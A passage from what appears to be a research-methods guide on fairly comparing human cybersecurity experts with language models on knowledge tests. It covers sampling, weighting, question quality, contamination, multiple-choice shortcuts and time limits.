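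Competition players are a good group to recruit for a study that makes a narrow claim. The five undergraduates who answered Ji and colleagues' questions played the same kind of contest that the questions came from. Their scores indicate how well such players know contest techniques, but provide little information about people who write security policies or watch for intrusions.

Some researchers invite a few specialists without using a sampling frame. *AICrypto* (2025) compared 17 models with three human experts on 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography. The best expert got 127 right, five fewer than the best model, OpenAI's o3. Results from a hand-picked group like this suggest how much a specialist can know, but they don't show how much a typical specialist knows.

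Researchers who need working professionals usually have to recruit through organisations. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems in which people work with AI, recommends this after finding that only three of 13 language-technology papers with user evaluations had recruited domain experts. One team testing a training system for mental health counsellors recruited through an online support platform where counsellors already worked. A security study might similarly recruit through an industry group in which banks share information about attacks. Using several sources also helps, because a result that holds for conference visitors, bank employees and association members is unlikely to come from the peculiarities of one group.

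### Quotas and refusals

A quota is the number of participants of a certain kind that researchers decide in advance to recruit. A study of 60 incident responders might require 20 juniors, 20 people in mid-career and 20 seniors, with half of each group from companies' own security teams and half from consultancies. When the ten places for consultancy juniors are full, the researchers turn away any more who apply and keep looking for seniors. The total number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the gap the researchers want to detect.

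Quotas by role matter because people in different jobs know different things, and quotas by seniority can also matter, even when everyone answers the same questions. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models and a group of professionals rated cybersecurity risks. The models gave lower ratings than the professionals did, and the gap was largest for senior staff and specialists, who also agreed more with one another. If the sample had included few senior staff, the models would have seemed closer to human judgement.

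Most participants in Scarano and colleagues' first study of automotive security came from universities. For their next study, they plan a more stratified sample, with participants from each of several defined groups.

A sample filled by quotas is still not random, because the ten senior consultants who agree to take part may know more than those who would have refused. Researchers should therefore record how many people they invited, how many refused and how many dropped out, and ask those who refuse for their role and years of experience. If those who refused average twelve years' experience and the participants average six, the human baseline is probably too low.

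Drop-outs can bias quiz results in the other direction. If players who get their first few questions wrong tend to quit while successful players carry on, most of the answers will come from the successful players. The overall score then overstates what the average player knows, unless the researchers calculate each player's score and then average those scores. Even that does not help if the players who quit are missing from the data.

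Kaur and colleagues report that 947 people started their questionnaire and 706 gave valid responses. Of the other 241, 168 did not finish, 68 contradicted their earlier claim to have development experience, and five gave identical or nonsensical answers. Papers rarely include this much detail. Serafini, Horstmann and Naiakshina reviewed 163 papers on studies of developers from 2017 to 2022 and found that only 30 reported the essential details of the study. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to disclose any feature of their recruitment that was likely to bias the sample.

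### Weighting the scores

If a sample has too few people from one group, researchers can give that group's scores more weight. Each person's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. The following example uses the 19 experienced participants in CyberMetric and invented workforce shares.

| Experience | Participants | Average score | Share of sample | Assumed share of workforce | Weight |
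|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | 10 | 69.75% | 52.6% | 25% | 0.475 |
| 5–10 years | 4 | 76.25% | 21.1% | 30% | 1.425 |
| More than 10 years | 5 | 85.75% | 26.3% | 45% | 1.71 |

The unweighted average is 75.3%. The weighted average is

0.25 × 69.75 + 0.30 × 76.25 + 0.45 × 85.75 = 78.9%.

Mistral 7B Instruct, which scored 78.75%, beats the unweighted average by more than three points but falls just short of the weighted one. If the workforce were younger, with shares of 60%, 25% and 15%, the weighted average would be 73.8%. The workforce figures therefore need to be accurate and to cover the same population as the claim. An association's survey of its own members, for example, covers only those members, who may differ from the wider workforce.

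Weighting reduces precision. Each veteran in the first calculation counts 3.6 times as much as each person with one to five years' experience, so one veteran's unusually poor performance affects the result more. The 19 people provide about as much precision as 14 equally weighted people would.

Weighting also can't correct for differences between the volunteers in a group and the rest of that group. Suppose the veterans who volunteered score five points higher than veterans in general would. Weighting by experience then increases the error in the overall average from 1.3 points to 2.25, because veterans count for 45% of the total instead of 26%.

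Weighting also cannot make up for groups that are missing from the sample. If no one in the sample works on industrial control systems, there are no scores from that group to weight. Researchers can also weight only by characteristics that they recorded and whose share in the population they know. They cannot correct for quiz enthusiasts being more likely to take part, for example, because nobody publishes the share of security professionals who enjoy quizzes.

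### Exclusion rules

Almost every study has to discard someone's answers, and the researchers should write down the rules for doing so before they see any scores. Tihanyi and colleagues disqualified two CyberMetric participants who had no security experience but scored 87.5% and 83.75%. Their wrong answers matched GPT-3.5's 92% of the time, and both admitted to using it. Excluding them was clearly right, and it lowered the beginners' average from 53.6% to 46.5%.

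But the researchers had become suspicious because the scores were surprisingly high for beginners. A veteran who used GPT-3.5 and scored 87.5% would not have stood out. If a study catches only the cheats whose scores look odd, the undetected ones raise the experts' average. It would be fairer to compare everyone's wrong answers with the models' and investigate every close match.

Researchers should also decide in advance how many questions a participant must answer for their score to count, and what to do if someone turns out not to have the job they claimed. A low score is not a good reason to exclude someone, since some professionals know little about the topic.

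### Consent and the fear of a poor score

Security professionals may avoid these studies because they don't want a record of getting, say, a third of the questions wrong in their own field. When Serafini, Gutfleisch and colleagues interviewed company developers about taking part in research, the developers worried about the effort and about performing badly on security tasks. Fear of performing badly can bias a human baseline upwards if people who expect to do badly refuse, or downwards if the most senior people refuse because they have the most reputation to lose.

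Before they agree to take part, participants should know that researchers will compare their scores with a model's, who will see the scores, and how to withdraw. Kaur and colleagues let people decide at the end of the questionnaire whether to submit their answers. They collected no identifying information except the email addresses of people who entered a prize draw, which they deleted afterwards. Letting people withdraw at the end makes it easier for them to agree at the start, but in a knowledge test, those who think they did badly may withdraw more often, so researchers should at least count the withdrawals.

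Employees recruited through their employer may find it hard to refuse a manager's request, and a manager who sees the results could use them in a performance review. The researchers should get consent from each employee privately, keep participants' identities and scores from the employer, and write these terms into the agreement with the company.

Removing names does not always make participants anonymous. Tihanyi and colleagues published each participant's score along with their gender, age range, highest degree and experience. These data are very useful to other researchers, but the sample was small and came partly from the team's own contacts, so a colleague who knew who had taken part could probably recognise some of them. Scarano and colleagues reported the score of their only senior industry expert, who is unlikely to mind because it was 92%, but someone who had scored 40% might. Researchers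 running a study this small can protect participants by publishing scores only for groups of at least five people and sharing individual data with other researchers who agree to keep it confidential.

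## Choosing and checking the questions

No test can cover everything that security professionals know, so the result depends on which parts of that knowledge the questions sample. Researchers can control this by writing a coverage plan before they collect any questions. The plan lists the topics, each topic's share of the questions, and the kind of knowledge to test.

### Coverage plans

Wang and colleagues took their 345 points of knowledge from three public roadmaps, which list what a future security expert should learn. Two practitioners sorted the points into three kinds, and a more experienced expert settled their disagreements. Factual knowledge only has to be memorised, such as web server status codes. Conceptual knowledge requires understanding, for example of how an encrypted connection works. Procedural knowledge requires practice, for example with Wireshark, a program that records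 network traffic.

The researchers then collected a text on each point. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote five questions for every topic it found in each text. Most of the questions came from manuals for tools and programming languages because these manuals are long.

| Kind of knowledge | Points | Share of points | Questions | Share of questions | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 121 | 35% | 660 | 6% | 94.85% |
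| Conceptual | 136 | 39% | 2,386 | 22% | 94.84% |
| Procedural | 88 | 26% | 8,004 | 72% | 81.83% |

Twelve of the 345 knowledge points, all about web technology or programming, account for 43% of the questions. GPT-4o scored 85.42% overall, but it would have scored about 91.5% if each kind of knowledge were weighted by its number of knowledge points. That difference of about six percentage points is much larger than the 1.6 percentage points between the best and fourth-best models.

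The right weighting of topics depends on the claim being tested. A study of incident responders could ask a dozen of them what they needed to know in the past month, and use their replies to set each topic's share of the questions. If 30% of the replies concerned containing an attack and 5% concerned legal reporting duties, a 60-question test would have 18 questions on containment and three on reporting.

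Tests written without a plan tend to fill up with questions about memorised facts, which are the easiest to write. *SecBench* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2024) contains 44,823 multiple-choice questions on security, of which 90.8% test recall and only 9.2% require reasoning. GPT-4o scored 91.8% on the recall questions and 82.8% on the reasoning questions.

In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) tested five models using a finer scale from education research, Bloom's taxonomy, whose six levels are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. The models did well at the lower levels and much worse at evaluating and creating. People may also find those two levels harder, so this doesn't prove that a test of higher levels would favour people. But a test of remembering alone covers the part of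 security knowledge where models are strongest.

### Where the questions come from

Experts can write new questions that no model has seen, but this takes a lot of their time. Researchers can also collect questions from the public. Jing and colleagues ran a contest in which experienced professionals graded each submission for quality, and better questions earned more credit. The contest produced about 34,000 multiple-choice questions and 3,087 short-answer questions.

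Having a model write the questions is much cheaper. Wang and colleagues paid $234.50 for 11,468 questions, or about two cents each, though people spent 672 hours checking them. But a test made with models may favor them. Tihanyi and colleagues used models at several stages in making CyberMetric, and each could have given models an advantage.

The questions were drawn from over 100,000 pages of standards, books, research papers and internet specifications. These were publicly available, so much of the text was probably in the models' training data. Questions about a standard's exact wording therefore favor the models over an engineer who may have read it once and then applied it for years.

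The researchers split the text into chunks of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used GPT-3.5 to write ten four-option questions for each chunk. The questions therefore cover what a model can extract from a document, such as definitions and recommendations, and leave out what people learn only on the job. Other models may also be better than people at recognising which option GPT-3.5 wrote as the correct answer.

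Another model, Falcon 180B, then removed 1.7% of the questions because of errors in language or meaning, and people removed a further 2.3%. Falcon also searched for questions that made no sense without the original document, such as those that mentioned "Figure 1". If Falcon misinterpreted a sound question and discarded it, the test lost a question that is confusing for models.

Finally, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mixtral checked the answer key, and human experts reviewed the questions that these models flagged. This step is the most likely to favour models. Suppose 100 answers in the key are wrong, and the models flag 80 of them, which the experts fix. On the other 20, the models give the same wrong answer as the key, so nobody reviews those questions. The test then marks models correct for repeating the key's mistake and marks down people who know the right answer.

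The 80 questions that people answered are a safer basis for comparison than the full set of 10,000, because experts checked all 80. But the models that had helped to make the test, or closely related models, ranked in five of the top six places on those 80. They were also among the strongest models of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the test favored them.

Other studies suggest that a model doesn't necessarily do best on questions it wrote. GPT-4 Turbo came fourth of 12 models on the questions it had written for Wang and colleagues. For the automotive study, GPT-4o wrote 160 questions from descriptions of real attacks on cars. Scarano and colleagues discarded 135, mostly because they were ambiguous or factually wrong, and edited the other 25. GPT-4o then got three answers wrong on the test and came fourth of five models.

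However, these rankings only compare models with each other. If questions written by a model suit all models, every model's score rises relative to people's scores, but the order of the models stays the same. To detect this advantage, researchers could have people write a second set of questions on the same topics. If the models lead by 25 points on the model-written questions and by 15 on the human-written ones, the source of the questions probably explains part of the lead.

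### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. If a model remembers the answers to a share *c* of the questions and would score *s* on new ones, its expected score is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*s*.

A model that would score 70% on new questions but remembers the answers to 20% of the test therefore scores 76%.

Keppler and colleagues took the questions for CyberCertBench from exam-dump sites, where people post certification exam questions with the answers, and checked every one. For copyright reasons, they don't publish the full set, but the original pages are still online, and companies that gather training data from the web can collect them. The models had clearly not memorised everything on these sites, since the best score on the questions about Fortinet products was only 62.4%.

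Researchers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on widely copied questions with its scores on less exposed ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates* (Keppler, Kunz and colleagues) compared scores on the computer security part of MMLU, a widely used test, with scores on 200 questions from Cisco exams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did about equally well on both. Qwen2, Mistral Large 2 and especially the Phi-3 models did worse on the Cisco questions, which could mean that they had seen the MMLU questions in training.

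But the Cisco questions may have been harder for the weaker models. They also came from a public website, so a model that scored equally on both sets might have seen both in training. The researchers concluded that they could not determine whether the models had seen the questions, because developers don't disclose their training data.

Another check removes the information needed to answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models questions with four identical options, four blank options or no options, and asked for the letter of the correct answer. Only a model that had memorised the letter could do well. The models rarely beat the score from always choosing the most common letter, so the researchers found no strong evidence of memorisation. The check would miss a model that had memorised the text of the answer but not its letter.

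The best protection is to write new questions after the model's training data was collected and keep them offline until the study is over. If the model can search the web, researchers also need to turn that access off.

Human participants may also have seen the questions before. A network engineer who prepared for a Cisco exam with the same dumps will remember some of the answers, so the formula above applies to that engineer too. Researchers should ask participants which exams they have prepared for and what materials they used, and check whether the human baseline changes when they exclude people who may have studied the same questions.

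### Errors in the answer key

Tihanyi and colleagues found four kinds of fault in the questions that models had flagged:

- Some questions had more than one correct answer.
- Some answers were out of date. The most widely used web server was Apache in 2015, for example, but Nginx in 2024.
- Some source documents were wrong, although they were reputable.
- Some questions still referred to a table or chapter that the test-taker could not see.

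Outdated advice can favour either the models or the experts, depending on the answer key. Many guidelines used to require a new password every 30 days, but the US standards agency NIST now recommends a change only if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. Tihanyi and colleagues expected most models to recommend regular changes, because most of their training documents do. An old answer key would therefore favour those models over an expert who follows the current advice, while a current key would do the opposite. RSAC similarly warns that a model will give the wrong answer if wrong answers outnumber correct ones in its training data.

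Wang and colleagues found faults in 1,726 of their 11,468 questions, or 15%. The answer key was wrong for 384 questions, 298 had several correct options, and 149 had no correct option. Together, these three faults affected 7.2% of the questions. Other faulty questions lacked necessary context, had little to do with their topic, or had options that were too obviously wrong.

Some doubtful questions probably passed the review. One is about which extra measure is recommended for a system with local authentication, where each computer checks passwords itself. The options are encrypting connections with SSL, managing users centrally, authenticating through the cloud, and making passwords weaker. The answer key lists SSL as correct. Wang and colleagues attributed the models' frequent mistakes on it to a gap in knowledge, but many professionals would recommend central management. Almost anyone can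 rule out weaker passwords, so the question effectively has three options.

### What a 3% error rate does near the ceiling

A few errors in the key matter little when scores are far apart, but they can reverse a comparison near the ceiling, the point where scores are too close to the maximum to separate the test-takers. Suppose that 3% of the answers in the key are wrong. Let *k* be the share of the sound questions that a test-taker gets right, and *a* the share of the faulty questions on which they choose the wrong answer that the key rewards. The score is

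*s* = 0.97*k* + 0.03*a*.

If the answer key is wrong on 3% of the questions, an expert who answers every question correctly scores 97%. A model that answers 98% of the other questions correctly and gives the key's wrong answer on every faulty one scores 98.1%, which is higher than the expert's score even though the model gave fewer correct answers.

Since *a* is unknown, each score is compatible with a range of knowledge.

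| Score | Share of sound questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 67% | 66.0% to 69.1% |
| 90% | 89.7% to 92.8% |
| 95% | 94.8% to 97.9% |
| 97% | 96.9% to 100% |

When a test has a few faulty questions, someone who scores 95% may know more than someone who scores 97%. But a model that scores 90% still did better on the sound questions than people who score 67%, whatever happened on the faulty ones.

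Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 200 to 300 of the 10,000 questions in their set (2–3%) are still faulty. GPT-4o answered only 39 more of those 10,000 questions correctly than GPT-4 Turbo, so the result can't establish which model has more cybersecurity knowledge.

### Independent double review

The best way to find errors is to have people answer the questions without seeing the answer key, because reviewers who see it first may talk themselves into accepting it. Wang and colleagues' annotators saw neither the key nor the source text, and a senior expert reviewed every question where their answer differed from the model's. They spent 672 hours, or about three and a half minutes per question.

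A small study can review its questions more carefully. Two specialists in the topic independently answer each question, note any other option they could defend, and name a current source for their answer. A third settles disagreements. For 60 questions at ten minutes each, the two specialists need 20 hours in total. None of the reviewers should take the test later.

If 5% of the questions are faulty and each reviewer catches 80% of the faults, one reviewer leaves 1% of the questions faulty and two leave 0.2%. The second figure assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently of each other. Two people who took the same course may share a misconception, so it helps to choose reviewers with different backgrounds.

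The participants' answers can reveal faults that the reviewers missed. On the five hardest questions in CyberMetric, people did no better than guessing. Two of these, about new recommendations on encryption and passwords, were also hard for models. The other three asked which document recommends elliptic curve cryptography, what monitoring systems are for, and what the main goal is of a strategy for governing information security.

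People who work in security surely have some idea of what monitoring systems are for, so they probably did badly because several of the options seemed reasonable. Removing those three questions would raise the experienced participants' average by about two points. Researchers should decide before the test how they will identify and handle such questions, because removing only the ones people did badly on would unfairly raise the human baseline.

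Another option is to start from a test already tried out on people. A concept inventory is a test designed to reveal misconceptions, usually by offering them as wrong options. Siddiq and colleagues describe several, including the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory, which has undergone psychometric validation. For this, researchers give the questions to many people and use statistics to check, for instance, whether those who do well on the whole test also do better on each question. If the highest scorers often miss a question, its answer key may be wrong.

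The inventory was designed for students, so experienced professionals and current models may score near its ceiling. Its wrong options reflect mistakes that people make, and models may make different ones. Siddiq and colleagues identified 51 recurring misconceptions about software security in models' answers. A new test could draw its wrong options from both people's and models' mistakes.

### Answering from the options alone

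Multiple-choice questions are quick to answer and easy to mark, but a test-taker may be able to choose the correct option without the knowledge the question is meant to test. In one automotive question, for example, the attacker permanently changes a car's software. Two of the options are sending an unexpected message over the car's network and listening to network traffic. Neither changes any software, so someone who knows little about cars can rule both out.

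In 2024, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave four models the answer options from three multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter would have.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, went further and trained a small model to pick the correct answer from the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave the options to 12 models without special training, and all scored well above chance. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports similar experiments on law exams. The table gives some results from these three papers.

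| Test | Model | Blind guessing | Score from the options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Small trained model | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | Small trained model | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | Small trained model | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common false beliefs) | Small trained model | 50% | 83% |
| ARC (school science) | GPT-5 | 25% | 55.7% |
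| LEXam (Swiss law exams) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25% | 22.8% |

Options written by models seem to make the problem worse. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro. When a model wrote an imitation of MMLU, including all the options, Chandak and colleagues' small model scored 61% without seeing the questions. This is a concern for security tests such as CyberMetric, whose options also came from a model.

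A model that can answer from the options alone may not do so when it also sees the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a set of 820 questions to detect reliance on the options alone, and found none in 12 models that saw both the question and the options.

Some of models' success at choosing answers without seeing the question also reflects real knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger studied the reasoning that models wrote down before answering. When a model tried to guess the hidden question on ARC, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if it then chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. If the options are four ways to respond to stolen passwords, a security expert could also guess the question and probably the answer.

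*BenchMarker* (2026) describes a tool that marks a question as having a shortcut only if models choose the right option without seeing the question and also fail to work out what the question was. An author can then rewrite the options so that the correct one no longer stands out.

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, neither filtering the questions nor rewriting the wrong options solved the problem. The Swiss law exams avoided it because their options only refer to numbered statements in the question. A similar security question might list four statements about a phishing attack and offer "1 and 3", "2 and 4", "only 2" and "none" as options. Without the statements, those options give no clue to the answer. However, the format requires more reading, which could disadvantage people under a time limit.

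Anyone who has written a security test can run the same check. If a model scores 50% on four-option questions when it sees only the options, the options need revising. Asking a few people to try it also helps, since they can notice that one option is longer or more carefully worded than the rest.

### Open-ended questions

Open-ended questions remove the clues in the options and the chance of a lucky guess. Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models on suitable questions from GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, with and without options. Without options, scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model scored 60%.

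RSAC reports a substantial drop in scores when models answered its questions open-ended, but it gives neither the size of the drop nor a human score on that version. The drop therefore does not show that people would have outscored the models, because people would also have found the open-ended questions harder. In the capture-the-flag study by Ji and colleagues, where both sides answered both formats, GPT-4o's lead over the students shrank from 24.5 points to 18 but remained clear.

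A fair comparison of question formats has to test the same content in each format. In SecBench, GPT-4o mini scored 88.8% on multiple-choice questions and 82.5% on short-answer ones. But 63% of the short-answer questions require reasoning, compared with 9% of the multiple-choice ones, so the difference in content could explain the whole difference in scores.

Many multiple-choice questions also cannot be used without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions in their two main tests because the answer was not specific or not unique. One CyberMetric question asks for a practice that NIST recommends for creating a strong password. It may have only one correct answer among its four options, but it has many without them. The question would have to be narrower, such as when NIST recommends changing a password.

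Open-ended questions take longer to answer and mark than multiple-choice ones. A practical compromise is to use multiple choice for most of the test and ask a quarter of the questions in both formats, giving each participant only one version of each. Readers can then see whether the gap between experts and models depends on the format.

### Correcting for guessing

Scores on different tests are hard to compare if guessing is easier on one of them. The automotive test has 15 true/false questions and 10 with four options. Someone who guesses blindly can expect 7.5 correct answers on the true/false questions and 2.5 on the others, for a total of 10 out of 25, or 40%.

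The formula for four-option tests, (4*s* − 1)/3, is one case of a general correction, in which *g* is the expected score from guessing:

(*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

When scores are rescaled so that 40% counts as zero, the human average falls from 64.7% to (64.7 − 40) / 60 = 41%, and the models' average falls from 91.2% to 85%. The gap grows from 26.5 points to 44. The lowest human score, 40%, becomes zero, and the 92% scored by the three best people becomes 87%.

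Correcting for guessing cannot change the ranking within a test, because it applies the same formula to every score, but it does matter when comparing scores from different tests. The players in AI Showdown got about 67% right and the automotive participants 64.7%. After correction, the scores are 56% and 41%. The gap widens because AI Showdown used four options for every question, while the automotive study did not.

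Scores corrected for guessing still overstate the knowledge of anyone who can rule out some of the options. Studies should report results for true/false and four-option questions separately, so that readers can see whether one format produced most of the gap between experts and models. Leaving out true/false questions is usually better, since blind guesses on them are right half the time.

### Making a test harder

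A test on which the best models score almost 100% can still show that they outperform people, but not how large their lead would be on harder questions. Keppler and colleagues made a harder version of CyberCertBench by removing every question that at least two of three small models answered correctly, which cut the set from 437 questions to 220. The leading models' scores fell only slightly, while the score of one of the small models used as a filter fell from 62% to 18%, partly because the filtering had removed most of the questions it could answer.

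This approach is risky in a comparison with people. It removes questions that are easy for models and keeps some that may be easy for people, so it can artificially shrink the models' lead. It can also raise the share of faulty questions, since small models tend to be marked wrong when the answer key is faulty. If 3% of the original 437 questions (about 13) were faulty and all of them remained, the error rate in the harder version would be 6%.

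More options can also make a test harder. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a method that combines the options of several questions into one list, and the model has to pick each question's answer from that list. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's score on one test, corrected for guessing, fell only from 99.98% with four options to 98.97% with 100. A person would need several minutes to read 100 options, so people's scores in this format would depend mostly on their patience.

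For a comparison with people, making the content harder is better. Researchers can write questions that require combining two facts or choosing between two defensible responses, then test the questions on a few professionals and a few models that will not take part in the study. If the models get nearly everything right, the researchers should write harder questions on the same topics in the same proportions, not simply keep the questions that the models missed.

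## Controlling time pressure and effort

People's scores depend on how long they have to answer and how hard they try. People tend to make more mistakes when they hurry, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A time limit can therefore lower the human baseline without affecting the model's score.

### What a clock does to people and models

Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, gave 295 French students 18 puzzles and randomly assigned each student to one of three time limits. Each puzzle showed a grid of nine figures with one missing, and students picked the missing figure from eight options.

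| Time limit | Average time used | Average score | Average confidence in an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 minutes | 58% | 63% |
| 20 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 51% | 56% |
| 10 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 47% | 52% |

Roughly 95% of the students without a time limit finished within 20 minutes, but students given a 20-minute limit still scored seven points lower. They hurried from the start, spending 21 seconds on the first puzzle, compared with 30 for students without a limit, and on average they finished with half their time left. Running out of time hardly mattered, because even the 10-minute group reached 98% of the puzzles.

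Gonthier found that the time limits also lowered accuracy among answers that had taken equally long. The students probably accepted answers on weaker evidence and checked less.

These puzzles test reasoning, and time pressure may affect memory for facts differently. The evidence from medicine is mixed. Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students*, describe an experiment in which senior residents diagnosed written cases. All had the same amount of time, but those who saw cues that they were behind schedule made 37% more errors. However, *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a review, mentions two studies that did not find this effect, and *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* did not find it among emergency physicians either. Like emergency physicians, incident responders may be used to working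 fast, so a security study should measure the effect of its time limit.

A time limit seldom affects a model the way it affects a person. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so if it only has to give a letter, it usually replies within seconds, and a 30-second limit changes nothing. A limit on how much text the model may write before it answers matters more. The time limit matters only if the model reasons at such length that it runs out of time.

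### The AI Showdown penalty

AI Showdown deducted more points the longer players took to answer. Sanchez gives several reasons for this penalty: it made the game more competitive, highlighted how quickly models respond, and tested whether people could answer by instinct in a "production" setting, for example by spotting keywords. Sanchez says this "proved true", citing how often players chose multi-factor authentication.

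Players who wrongly chose multi-factor authentication may have known better but hurried, may have believed it was right, or may have had no idea and picked the most familiar option. More time would mainly help those who hurried. To separate haste from ignorance, the researchers would need a comparison group without the penalty, and Sanchez mentions none. They would also need to count how often players chose multi-factor authentication when it was wrong, since choosing it when it was right may show knowledge.

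The penalty also gives players a reason to accept more mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 100 points minus three for every second taken, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A player who is 70% sure after five seconds can expect 0.70 × 85 = 59.5 points. If ten more seconds would make the player 80% sure, the expected score falls to 0.80 × 55 = 44 points. A player who wants to win therefore answers early and gets 30% of such questions wrong instead of 20%. RSAC compared people with models by their error rates, although the game had rewarded people for speed as well as accuracy.

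### Seconds per question

Other security studies report times that work out at between half a minute and a minute per question.

| Study | Questions | Total time | Seconds per question | What the time means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | 80 | 40–60 minutes | 30–45 | The researchers' estimate for an expert |
| SECURE | 75 | 78 minutes | 62 | The average time people took |
| CTFKnow | 120 | 120 minutes | 60 | The maximum time allowed |

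The SECURE participants took an average of 25, 23 and 30 minutes for the three sets of questions. Bhusal and colleagues don't say how many questions were in each set. If each set had 25, people spent an average of 60, 55 and 72 seconds per question. The slowest set also had the lowest human score, 68%. In that set, people had to read a record of a software flaw before judging a statement about it, so they probably spent the extra time reading.

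The average time per question in CTFKnow combines two question types that take different amounts of time. Mee et al. found that fewer short-answer questions than multiple-choice questions fit into a fixed testing time. Ji and colleagues gave their five students 30 open-ended and 90 multiple-choice questions. A student who spent two minutes on each open-ended question would have had only 40 seconds for each multiple-choice question.

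These speeds are fairly normal for exams. In *A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items*, physicians averaged 59 and 48 seconds per four-option question on the two exams studied. In *Identification of parameters for electronic distance examinations*, veterinary candidates used 47 to 57 of their allotted 90 seconds.

The averages therefore show no sign of extreme time pressure, but some participants may still have felt rushed. Questions also need different amounts of time. Naming the author of a standard takes a few seconds, while converting the network mask 255.255.248.0 to its short form, /21, takes some arithmetic. *The equation for medical multiple-choice question testing time estimation* recommends basing exam time on the length and difficulty of the questions and on whether they require recall, comprehension or application. Only an experiment that varies the time allowed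 can show whether people would have scored higher with more time.

### Choosing a time limit

Setting no time limit is usually best when a study makes a claim about knowledge. Testing may not take much longer without one. In Gonthier's study, half of the students without a limit finished within about 11 minutes, and the slowest took 30.

A generous time limit is easier to schedule than unlimited time. Weiner and colleagues recommend giving everyone who takes a medical exam the longest extension now available to people with disabilities, typically double time. In Gonthier's experiment, however, even a generous limit lowered scores. Gonthier suggests telling participants that most people can finish comfortably within the limit. This is easy to do, although the experiment did not test it.

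Researchers can also base the time limit on a pilot. They might ask 20 people from the target population to take the test without a limit, then allow as long as the second-slowest person took. But if the claim is about the first ten minutes of an attack, the limit should match the time available in the real task.

van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, based their limits on an earlier study in which clinicians took an average of 6.1 minutes to answer a question. They gave 109 medical students and clinicians three, six or nine minutes per question to search the medical literature. Each person worked under all three limits, in an order that varied between participants. They answered 41% of questions correctly under high time pressure and 65% under low pressure.

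The researchers appear to have classified time pressure by whether participants said they had enough time. Participants may have felt more rushed on difficult questions, which would exaggerate the effect of time pressure. They scored about five points lower on the high-pressure questions than on the low-pressure ones even before they could search. Sorting the answers by the assigned time limit avoids this problem.

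Another method is to score each person twice, once at the time limit and again after extra time. In AIR's *AAMC-MCAT Speededness Study I*, people taking a medical school admission test swapped their pencils for red pens when the time ran out, then had 50% more time. A computer-based test can do the same by saving the answers at the limit and letting people continue. But people will still have hurried before the limit, so the difference between the two scores may understate the limit's effect.

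### Random assignment to short and long limits

The clearest way to measure the effect of a time limit is to randomly assign people to different limits. In a hypothetical study, 120 incident responders answer the same 60 questions. Half the responders, chosen at random, get 20 seconds per question, and the rest get 90 seconds. The model takes the test once, under its usual conditions.

| | 20 seconds | 90 seconds |
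|---|---|---|
| Human score | 67% | 76% |
| Model score | 91% | 91% |
| Gap | 24 points | 15 points |
| People who wrongly chose multi-factor authentication | 35% | 20% |

The longer time limit removes nine points of the 24-point gap. The other 15 could come from differences in knowledge or from other confounds, such as fatigue. Haste also explains why some participants choose multi-factor authentication. The 20% who still choose it with 90 seconds may believe it is right, be guessing, or need even more time.

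A third group given three minutes per question could test whether 90 seconds was enough. If this group also scores about 76%, lack of time was probably no longer lowering scores at 90 seconds.

The researchers should also check whether extra time helps some participants more than others. *Do Time-Constraints Matter?* reports an experiment on multiple-choice exams in which extra time benefited men more than women. People who take the test in a second language may need longer to read the questions.

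### The model's reasoning, attempts and cost

A model's reasoning budget is the amount of text it may write while working out an answer. For the multiple-choice questions in SECURE, Bhusal and colleagues told the models to reply with only a letter, which left no room for written reasoning. On two other tasks, they also asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to explain how they reached their answers. Accuracy on statements about software flaws rose from 87.6% to about 90% for GPT-4 and from 85.2% to 89% for Llama. GPT-4's average error in calculating severity ratings fell from 0.81 points to 0.64, but the calculations took up to 35 times as long.

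Written reasoning probably helps most when a question requires several steps, as the network mask question does. It can't supply a fact that the model never learned, though it may help the model rule out wrong options.

Many newer models reason before they answer, and users can often choose how much. In 2025, Ji and colleagues reported that their software for playing hacking contests solved 73 of 100 challenges, and 11 more when it used o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length. The gain may not all come from the reasoning, since o1 differs from earlier models in other ways. Contest challenges also require much more than recall. To measure the effect of reasoning on a knowledge test, researchers need to run the same model on the same questions with different limits on how much it reasons.

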